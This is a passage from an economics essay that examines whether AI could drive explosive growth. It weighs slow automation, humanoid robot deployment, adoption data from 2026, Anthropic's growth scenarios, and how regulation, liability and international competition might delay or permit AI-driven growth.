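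The slowest automation that Erdil and Besiroglu find plausible takes 30 to 40 years from the point where AI begins to speed up growth. If a 10,000-fold gain is spread evenly over that time, growth is 36% a year over 30 years or 26% over 40. For a hundredfold gain, the rates are only 17% and 12%. Their slowest case therefore doesn't clear the threshold for explosive growth by itself, and whether growth gets there depends heavily on how evenly the gains arrive.

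### Computing, data and physical work

The case for slow automation is that tasks may differ widely in how much computing power and data they take to automate. Translating a letter may take a modest amount, while repairing a boiler in a cramped cellar may take many orders of magnitude more. Developers can increase computing power and data only gradually, so if the range is wide enough, decades will pass between automating the first economically important tasks and automating the last.

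Erdil and Besiroglu reply that detailed studies of AI progress don't support such a wide range. The largest plausible gap they found in these studies is about 10 orders of magnitude in training computation. They cite estimates from computer vision that more efficient software halves the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. Together with hardware costs that halve every 2.5 years, this would close the gap in 19 to 29 years even if nobody spent more on training.

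This reply works better for computing than for data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of people doing physical work such as fixing boilers. Someone has to collect that data with real machines in real buildings, and cheaper chips help with only part of that work. *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, an article from the early years of chatbots, similarly argues that people who expect AI to solve robotics quickly assume the field lacks intelligence, when it may lack real-world experiments.

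The same article shows that much of the dispute is about robots. Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who reviewed Davidson's study and found 30% growth implausible, acknowledged that robots able to match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth". Erdil thought that automating every remote job would probably not be enough for explosive growth, because most jobs involve physical work.

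### Robots in 2026

Factories have used robots for decades, and companies worldwide installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026). Most of these robots repeat one motion in a place built around them. The objection concerns work in places built for people. The nearest measure of progress there is the market for humanoid robots, which is tiny but growing fast.

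The federation counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many did no productive work, because research institutes and companies had bought them to collect training data. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, puts the number installed that year at about 20,000 and the number actually working in the low thousands (Nexithon Technologies, *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger*, 2026). Shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Yu, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, 2026), but in October most humanoids were still in laboratories and showrooms (Sellers, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, 2026).

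Agility Robotics has one of the longest commercial records in humanoid robotics, and in November it became the first US-listed company that makes only humanoids. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from selling robots. Nexithon Technologies, an investment site, counts nine facilities that have committed to the robots but only one deployment that a customer has confirmed. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, due to ship in 2027, but the order is from a single related party.

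*New Labor Clocks In*, from City News Service, describes a Chinese wheel-bearing factory where 15 humanoid robots load parts into machines. They succeed more than 98% of the time, after about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated adjustments for oil stains, changing light and people walking past. Each loading takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. In a year the robots ran for around 1,000 hours and handled just over 60,000 parts. If each part needed one loading, one skilled worker could have done that in about 250 hours, or just over six weeks of full-time work.

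The factory still has a reason to use humanoid robots. A fixed robotic arm needs only 10 seconds per part, but it can't adapt when the production line switches to another product, which happens often at smaller manufacturers. City News Service reports that humanoids are at least eight years away from doing more technical work in car production, such as fitting wiring harnesses.

These numbers are strong evidence that general-purpose robots contribute almost nothing to output today, but weaker evidence about what they will contribute in 2040. Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, or about 90% a year. At that pace, shipments would pass a billion a year around 2040. Robots may not be able to do enough useful work to sustain that growth, since companies are unlikely to buy millions of machines that take twice as long as a person to load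 a bearing.

### Whether the gains come late

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth would eventually become very fast even if automation took longer than 40 years. With steady automation, growth is slow at first because the tasks still done by humans limit output, and it speeds up sharply as the last of those tasks are automated.

The earlier formula for the case where workers move can show this with one change. Let machines be 100 times as productive as people, instead of infinitely productive, so that full automation raises output a hundredfold, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's own illustration. Output as a multiple of its starting level is then

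[f + (1−f)·100^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, this becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.9f)². Suppose machines take over 2.5% of the original tasks every year, so full automation takes 40 years. Output grows 4.7% in the first year. After 20 years, people do half the tasks and output has a little more than tripled. Growth passes 30% only in the last three years and reaches 50% in the final one. If the same total gain were spread evenly, output would grow 12% every year.

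The surge depends on automating every task, though. The table below shows peak annual growth if automation proceeds at an even pace and then stops for good, leaving some share of tasks to people. It excludes all other sources of growth.

| Share of tasks people keep for good | Automation takes 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110% | 50% | 24% |
| 5% | 68% | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 47% | 22% | 11% |
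| 20% | 27% | 13% | 7% |

Growth never becomes explosive in a 40-year transition if people keep a tenth of the tasks, or even in a 20-year transition if they keep a fifth. If machines end up doing everything, a lower σ makes the final surge sharper. At σ = 0.3, growth during an 80-year transition peaks at 46% instead of 24%. If people keep a tenth of the tasks, the same change in σ raises the 40-year peak only from 22% to 23%. Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore largely right that full automation is hard to reconcile with slow growth, but their reply does little to address the view that people will keep some tasks permanently.

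The assumption of an even pace is also generous. According to the objection, the last tasks are the hardest, so automation should slow down as it nears the end. Suppose machines take over 5% of the *remaining* human tasks each year, three times the rate that Jones and Tonetti measured for the past. At σ = 0.5, growth would start just under 10% and decline from there. The pace might be steadier, though, because inventors have the most to gain from automating the scarcest tasks, as Coey argues, and by then there would be far more computing power and research to apply to them. No economy has come near the end of this process, so there is no data on it.

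Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, though they find this objection more compelling than most of the others. Their conclusion seems reasonable for office work, where the gap between easy and hard tasks has been closing quickly. They give less support for it in physical work, because their estimates of the gap concern computation, whereas the robots in the bearing factory lacked practice.

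### Why working technology goes unused

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's full economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They argue that progress in AI methods, the building of applications, and the adoption of those applications each happen on their own timescale.

Economists often use the factory motor as an example of slow adoption. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories first used electricity only to replace the steam engine. One big motor turned the same overhead shafts and belts, and the savings were small. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This redesign required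 new buildings, new engineers and a generation of managers who had learned the method. In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

A rough calculation shows how such a delay affects growth. Adoption of new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and fast in the middle. Suppose output grows in step with adoption, and adoption takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. A tenfold gain in output then produces growth of 9% a year at the steepest point. For growth to peak at 30% a year, adoption would have to go from 10% to 90% in less than ten years. With a hundredfold gain, it could take 19 years.

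Reorganization also distorts productivity statistics, an effect that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of output. It assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around AI, and output falls to 90. The redesign is an investment, like a new building, but accountants and statistical agencies mostly don't record it as one, so productivity appears to fall by 10%. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity then rises faster than actual productivity, because the statistics include the returns on the investment but not the investment itself.

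The J-curve can explain why a useful technology has no visible effect on productivity for some years, but the effect is too small to hide anything close to explosive growth. Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while that investment is increasing. If US firms raised their uncounted spending on reorganization from zero to 2% of GDP a year over four years, measured growth would be about half a percentage point too low in each of those years.

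Caution is another reason to adopt AI slowly. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, cite theoretical work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on technologies that could cause a disaster. In their model, gradual adoption is best because early users find out how large the risk is while everyone else can still avoid it. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as years pass without an accident. Legal barriers and distrust of unreliable systems can delay adoption further.

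A 2023 survey of AI researchers is weak evidence for slow adoption. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites the survey and says the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The 69-year gap probably arose because one question asked about tasks and the other about occupations.

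### How much US firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Yu and colleagues report that in late April 2026, 19.8% had used it in some business function and 23% expected to within six months. By December the share was about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Comparisons with earlier years need care because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. By that narrower measure, use rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4 points in the following year, to 10%. AI use is more common among large firms, at 35% of those with at least 250 employees in March 2026.

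Surveys of workers show wider but shallower use. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026 and 16% used it daily (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Frequent users said they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort or how much they collaborate. In an earlier Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February, 50% used AI and 13% used it daily, so daily use rose by three percentage points in about half a year. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* reports that only about one in ten employees in organizations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

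Effects on profits and productivity are harder to find. In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. That rate is consistent both with an economy on the way up the J-curve and with one in which AI doesn't matter much.

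Yu and colleagues looked for deeper AI use than surveys can detect. They collected the annual reports that 510 large US companies filed with the securities regulator from 2016 to 2025, extracted every paragraph about AI, and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). Companies face legal penalties for false statements in these reports, which should discourage hype. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4 (AI used in production, with financial results expected). In 2022, 5% scored 4 or 5. Technology companies account for about two thirds of those that scored 5 in 2025. Outside that sector, the figures imply that roughly one company in seven scored 4 or 5.

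Yu and colleagues found a J-curve in profits. Among technology companies, the average profit margin was 14.4% at the lowest adoption score, 12.4% in the middle and 17.4% at the top. They found no link between adoption and revenue per employee, and they present these results only as correlations. The higher margin at the top may come partly from how the scale defines deep adoption. The top score requires AI to be central to a company's financial performance, and the technology group includes chip and software makers, some of which earn high margins by selling AI.

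*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies organizations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, using internal data from OpenAI, which employs or pays all five authors. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that had signed up by June 2025 it grew almost fourfold, so about half the growth came from existing customers. Workers used ChatGPT mostly for writing, communication and pulling together information, and people early in their careers used it most. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work. The growth in text may not reflect an equal growth in value, because newer models may write longer answers. Still, the result shows that counting adopters misses a large part of the change, because firms that already have AI keep using more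 of it.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Measured by the share of work it is used for, AI adoption is still at an early stage. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that in mid-2026 AI could significantly affect about 14% of the work in the US economy and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. People who expect fast growth point out that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, since half of US employees were using it little more than three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But this comparison makes AI adoption look further along than it is, because it counts a worker who asks a chatbot for help a few times a year as a user, while the electricity figure measures how much of the work electric motors did.

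A more important difference is that a capable AI agent might redesign the workplace, which an electric motor could not do. A firm has to rearrange a job around a tool that does only part of it, but an agent that could do the whole job could be given the same accounts, instructions and manager as a new remote worker, leaving the firm much less to rearrange. Agents could also map a company's processes, clean up its data, write the software that connects its systems, and train its staff. Firms that refuse to change could lose customers to new ones built around AI. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a broader version of this view, in which superintelligence changes the world very soon after it arrives, even though electricity and the internet took decades.

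AI agents might speed up their own adoption, and this is the best reason to doubt that history is a good guide. Current data can't settle the question, because the overwhelming majority of the ChatGPT use that Chatterji and colleagues measured was ordinary chat rather than work by agents. But the argument applies to only some of the causes of delay. An agent can draft a new workflow in an afternoon, but a hospital still has to negotiate it with its staff, wait for old contracts to expire and run the new system beside the old one until people trust it. Where the work is physical, somebody also has to install machines and rebuild rooms. Competition from new firms is slow too in sectors such as hospitals, schools and utilities, where new entrants are rare.

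### What 15% growth would take

A September 2026 paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, published by the Anthropic Institute, puts numbers on the combination of capability and adoption. The researchers are on the economics team of Anthropic, which develops AI and has an interest in how people see its effects. Their three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached.

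In the model, the effect of AI depends mainly on the product of three inputs: the share of work that AI can affect, the share of that work for which people use it, and the productivity gain from each use. The model also takes as inputs how often AI replaces workers instead of assisting them and how many new tasks appear for people. It sets σ at 0.5.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
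| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth in the year to 2030** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
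| **Unemployment** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth of 15% thus requires the share of work done with AI to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years. AI would then be doing almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly all of it without a person involved. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, adds that this would likely require self-improving AI and quick adoption.

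The model can also isolate the effect of slow adoption. Suppose AI becomes as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people use it for only a fifth of the work it can do, as in the modest scenario. The product of the three main inputs then falls from 0.24 to 0.08, not far above the 0.054 of the substantial scenario. Growth in the year to 2030 would be around 6% instead of 15%. Most Americans seem to expect AI's use to lag behind its abilities. In a survey of 10,980 adults for the paper, the median respondent thought that by 2030 AI would match professionals at six of eight listed tasks, but that people would use it for only 40% of what it could do.

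Even the extreme scenario reaches only half the threshold for explosive growth, and it covers one country. It is too low as an upper limit because Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and also advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Several outside economists who read a draft told them that they may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress, but some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. In that scenario, AI does almost half of cognitive work in 2030. A few more years at that pace would automate the rest, and further growth would have to come from better AI, more research or robots.

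### Small gains or slow ones

The modest scenario is close to the best-known low estimate, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He also multiplies three numbers: the share of tasks AI can help with (about 20%), the share of those for which firms will find it worthwhile within ten years (23%), and the cost saving on each task (about 14%). He concludes that productivity would rise by about 0.7% over the whole decade, and GDP by roughly 1%.

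The first two numbers imply that AI will do 4.6% of all work within a decade. The share in mid-2026 was about 1.4%, so adoption data don't yet contradict his forecast. But the evidence behind his numbers is dated. The 20% comes from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, the 23% from a study of computer vision, and the cost saving from experiments in which early chatbots helped people with parts of their jobs. The calculation is a sensible estimate for AI of that kind, but we can learn little from it about systems that could do whole jobs, which is the case that matters for explosive growth.

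Growth could also stay moderate because large gains arrive slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. They also see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

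Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI's gains will be delayed, but they don't set a ceiling on those gains or say how large they will eventually be. The size matters because a tenfold gain spread over 30 years would leave growth far below the threshold, while a 10,000-fold gain would still push growth past it. They also don't treat the delays as fixed. For example, they accept that clinical trials are a real bottleneck, since trials take years however quickly AI finds promising molecules, but they ask which parts of drug testing could safely become faster.

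## Regulation and public resistance

Clinical trials delay new drugs partly because diseases take time to run their course, and partly because the law requires companies to run trials before selling a drug. AI might shorten the first delay, but only legislators and regulators can shorten the second. They could also add delays by limiting how developers train AI, reserving certain work for people, or making AI expensive to use through copyright and liability law. Even without new rules, existing ones on buildings, power plants, medicines and licensed professions will apply to whatever AI designs or makes.

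Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they give it as a reason not to be very confident in their forecast.

Suppose the law keeps a quarter of all work, measured by cost, in human hands, while AI makes everything else free and unlimited. The formulas for partial automation then give these results:

| | Total rise in output | Annual growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
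|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, workers stay in their fields | 4-fold | 15% | 5% |
| σ = 0.5, workers move to protected jobs | 16-fold | 32% | 10% |
| σ = 0.3, workers stay | 1.8-fold | 6% | 2% |
| σ = 0.3, workers move | 7.2-fold | 22% | 7% |

Only one of the eight growth rates is above 30%, and it depends on displaced workers moving into the protected jobs within a decade. That would be difficult because a law that reserves work for people usually specifies who may do it. A displaced accountant, for example, would need about ten years of training to become a surgeon. A fairly modest legal restriction could therefore keep a country's growth below the threshold, if it lasted. Whether enough countries would adopt such restrictions is a separate question.

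### Limits on training

AI performance depends heavily on the amount of computing power and data used in training. Large training runs need large data centers, which are hard to hide, so Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce limits on runs above roughly 10^27 operations for some time. At first only a few governments would have to act, chiefly the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips. To prevent explosive growth for good, governments would have to keep the limits in place indefinitely.

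Falling costs make limits on AI training harder to enforce every year. In a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu estimated that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*). At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the legal limit and inspecting smaller and smaller computers. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the human brain needs very little energy and data, so in principle human-level AI could too, and systems that small would be extremely hard to police.

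This is a good argument that governments can't keep a capability secret or rare forever, but a weaker one about growth. One person training an illegal model in a garage would not noticeably raise gross world product. Growth of 30% a year would take hundreds of millions of digital workers, running in data centers that draw huge amounts of power and serving companies that file accounts and pay taxes. A government that had lost control of training could still regulate those data centers and their customers.

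### Work reserved for people

Legislatures, courts and professional bodies can all restrict who does a job. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of laws that bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision. Such rules apply only in the country or state that makes them. They last as long as their supporters can defend them, which may be a long time when the supporters' own jobs are at stake. About a fifth of US workers hold a government license for their work, so a protected share of a quarter is plausible. It is probably too high, though, because much of what licensed workers do, such as keeping records, does not legally require a license.

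Requiring a person to do the work restricts output far more than requiring a person to check it. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes to read a scan, and a new law lets AI read it as long as the radiologist spends one minute checking the result. Each radiologist can then handle ten times as many scans. If all the protected work in the earlier example became ten times as productive in this way, and no workers moved into or out of it, the limit on total output would rise from four times today's level to forty. Reaching that limit in ten years would mean growth of 45% a year.

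Regulators may not accept a quick signature as supervision. Under the European Union's AI Act, software that screens job applicants can count as high-risk, which brings extra legal duties. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, an employer does not necessarily escape those duties by having a person formally make the final decision, because the duties depend on how much the software influences the outcome. A supervision rule comes close to a ban if it requires supervisors to redo most of the analysis.

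### Copyright and liability

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that a broad reading of copyright law could make it hard to earn money from AI, which would discourage investment. For that to happen, courts or legislatures in the main markets would have to adopt that reading and keep to it. So far copyright has mostly added to developers' costs. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and it went on training models. The CLEAR Act, a bipartisan US bill announced by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), would require developers to give notice of the copyrighted works in their training data before they release a model. That would help authors demand payment, but it would not restrict development or deployment.

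Liability law works like a tax on unreliable systems. Suppose an AI agent saves an insurer $100 on every claim it handles, and each serious mistake costs the insurer $10,000 in damages. If the agent makes such a mistake in one claim out of 50, expected damages are $200 per claim and the insurer will not use it. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, expected damages are $10 per claim and the insurer will use it. Liability therefore delays adoption until the technology is reliable enough, and has little effect after that.

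The exception is harm so large that nobody will insure against it. This happened with nuclear power, and in 1957 the US Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents so that companies would build reactors. Lawmakers who want the benefits of AI could do the same.

### Rules that already exist

Unlike these restrictions, older rules stay in force without anyone having to act, and explosive growth may be impossible until thousands of national and local bodies change them. Clancy lists many examples. US carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission and environmental reviews, drug companies need approval based on clinical trials, and autonomous aircraft need clearance from the aviation regulator. Doctors, lawyers, accountants, engineers, architects, plumbers and cosmetologists need licenses. He expects governments to adapt these rules to advanced AI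 eventually, but thinks democratic policymaking will make this slow.

Eli Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023) argues that rules like these explain why computers and the internet did so little for productivity. Problems that software does not solve hold back the largest parts of the US economy. In big cities, land-use policy is the main reason housing is expensive. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline, a transmission line or a mine faces years of permits, lawsuits and public opposition. The Biden administration opposed cutting the crew of a cargo train by even one person. The cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, according to a figure Dourado takes from the news site STAT, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. Media is the one sector he is sure AI will disrupt, since anyone may publish, but it makes up only about 2% of world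 output.

The growth formulas support Dourado's emphasis on large sectors. Health care accounts for about 18% of US GDP and housing for about 16%. If AI made everything else free while productivity in those two sectors stood still, output at σ = 0.5 would triple, or rise ninefold if workers moved into them. Spread over ten years, that is annual growth of 12% or 25%, so these two heavily regulated sectors would be enough to keep the country below the threshold.

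But productivity in these sectors is unlikely to stop growing completely. Hospitals could automate their billing without a change in the law, and a new drug can replace an operation once regulators approve it. Dourado was also writing about the AI of early 2023 and asking whether it would end decades of slow growth, which would take much less than 30% growth a year.

His reliance on mostly American examples also weakens his argument. China has built more than 45,000 kilometers of high-speed railway since 2008, while the United States has yet to finish a comparable line. Both countries had access to the same technology. If the main obstacle is local law, growth can start wherever the law is more permissive.

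### What one permissive country could do

Restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere to prevent explosive growth in gross world product. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output, about the US share, lets AI raise its growth to 40% a year, while strict rules hold everyone else to 3%. World growth is 12% in the first year and passes 30% after seven years, as the permissive country's share of the world economy rises. If that country started with only a tenth of world output, this would take eleven years.

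This calculation assumes that the permissive country can keep importing the materials it needs from a slow-growing world, but its trading partners could refuse to supply them. Still, if the country faced no other obstacles, restrictions covering three quarters of the world economy would delay explosive growth by less than a decade.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect at least some countries to defect, because the possible gains are orders of magnitude larger than those from other recent inventions and governments will see AI as a matter of national security. Leaders of AI companies also make the national security argument. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation to slow AI progress but rejected a halt, partly to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei has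 a commercial interest in avoiding a halt, but many politicians share his worry about rival states.

Erdil and Besiroglu also cite the laws Britain used to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. Starting in the 1780s, these laws banned the export of important machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers still got machines, blueprints and people out of the country. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the machinery there largely from memory. By the 1840s the bans seemed pointless, and Parliament repealed them.

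The episode is good evidence that useful technology leaks across borders, but it doesn't show how much faster the machines would have spread without the bans. It is also a poor test of whether governments can restrain a technology, because Britain adopted the machines at home as fast as it could. The closest modern parallel, the US restriction on selling advanced chips to China, has also leaked. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. It also reports that Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centers, a loophole that the US Commerce Department addressed in November. Even if chip controls slow AI in China, they don't slow it in the United States.

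### Technologies that rules held back

Some technologies did stall for decades. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. American utilities canceled more than 100 reactors ordered in the 1960s and 1970s. Two reactors that came online in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were the first that an American company both began and completed this century. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Regulation was only part of the cause. Demand for electricity also slowed, interest rates rose and gas became cheap. France, with much the same technology but strong state support, raised nuclear's share of its electricity from about 8% in 1973 to 75% in 1990.

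A rich country or region can evidently refuse a technology for a generation. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and President Trump did not order regulators to lift the ban until June 2025. The European Union has kept genetically modified crops almost entirely out of its fields since the late 1990s. Its farmers plant about 100,000 hectares of them, out of about 200 million worldwide. But European rules did not stop farmers in the Americas from planting these crops.

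Nuclear power, supersonic flight and genetically modified crops all had close substitutes. Coal and gas plants make the same electricity as a reactor, slower planes reach the same cities, and conventional seeds produce the same crops. The public gave up fairly little when these technologies were restricted, so there was never much pressure to lift the restrictions. AI that can do most human work has no comparable substitute, and a country that refused it might give up most of its potential income.

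Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Countries coordinate on nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have spread anyway. But in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later nine do. Treaties, alliances and the difficulty of making the materials have together kept nuclear weapons out of most countries, so the comparison supports Erdil and Besiroglu less than it first appears to. Still, those nine countries produce more than half of GWP, so advanced AI could bring explosive growth even if it spread only that far.

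The comparisons to weapons and nuclear energy each fit a different part of AI. Building the most capable systems resembles building weapons, because a government that stops has to worry about what its rivals will do. Using AI in hospitals, courts and construction resembles nuclear energy, because it affects voters' safety, jobs and neighborhoods. A government could race to build the best AI and still forbid its use in practicing medicine. International rivalry is therefore a strong reason to expect development to continue, but a weaker reason to expect wide civilian use.

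Military competition also gives governments a reason to allow civilian use of AI. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 30%, the first will be about a tenth the size of the second after ten years. Few governments that care about military power would accept that for long. Rules will most likely delay AI in protected sectors by years or a couple of decades, with large differences between countries. A permanent block would need nearly all countries to agree, and no government has yet proposed such an agreement for AI in ordinary jobs.

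### Would the gains force reform?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), by the economist Samuel Hammond, argues that present institutions could not support explosive growth. Hammond expects AI to bring a large but temporary acceleration, and he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30%. He rejects China's rapid growth as a precedent because China started from a much lower base. He compares the difference to accelerating in a car, where people can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time would be deadly. He concludes that anyone who expects growth to break through regulation is implicitly forecasting massive violations of property rights and a change of political regime.

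In the United States, a long-distance power line often takes ten years to permit and build. An economy growing at 30% a year would be almost fourteen times as large by the time the line opened. To build lines fast enough to keep up, the government would have to override landowners, neighbors and courts on a scale that current law does not allow.

This is a persuasive description of the United States today, but legislatures can change the law without abolishing property rights. In 1846, Britain's Parliament passed 263 acts for new railways, which typically let the companies compel owners to sell their land. The British economy was growing at only a few percent a year, so the railway boom is no precedent for 30% growth, but it does suggest that institutions can speed up when enough powerful people stand to profit. Hammond shows that explosive growth would require political change, but he doesn't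 estimate how likely that change is.

Besiroglu thinks AI might weaken the public's ability to resist it. If machines do most work cheaply, workers lose the bargaining power they have because they are needed. Governments could automate the suppression of protests, and companies could put data centers far from cities, where they would be harder to sabotage. The people who profit from AI might then write the rules. Besiroglu calls this very unfortunate, and he concludes only that it is hard to be confident either way about the effect of regulation.

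Clancy answers that this theory assumes AI is already very powerful. If regulation and other obstacles keep its benefits small, political pressure to remove those obstacles may never develop. This is a real problem for the argument that the gains will lead countries to drop the rules, because the rules determine how much of the gains people see. A country with looser rules could create that pressure elsewhere by demonstrating the benefits.

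### Law and opinion in late 2026

Most current proposals address accidents and loss of control, and few would reserve work for people. The table below lists the main proposals as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Development and deployment |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Introduced in the Senate | Deployment, through licensing |
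| FRONTIER Act (US) | Revised version of a July bill | Deployment of models judged dangerous |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | In a House committee | Deployment, after an incident |
| Sanders–Casar bill (US) | Proposed | Development of superintelligence, permanently |
| White House accord with AI companies | Signed in September, voluntary | Neither |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Start dates from 2026 to 2028 | Neither; they require disclosure or audits |
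| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Deployment in certain uses |
| US–China talks | No published limits | Neither so far |
| Local votes on data centers | More than 40 measures passed | Neither directly; they limit where companies can build |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main US bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It is also the only one that could limit how fast AI improves, because it would let a government center cap the growth of capabilities or the resources that go into developing new models.

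That power could greatly affect growth, depending on how the center used it. In the example at the start of this section, spreading a sixteenfold gain over 30 years instead of ten cuts annual growth from 32% to 10%. Milder proposals would have much less effect. Amodei suggests that a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Over ten generations of models, a 90-day wait each time would add about two and a half years.

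SAFE would need substantial Republican support to survive a veto. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but President Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far. Even if it became law, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later, although Hashim and colleagues note that the power to issue emergency halts would come almost immediately.

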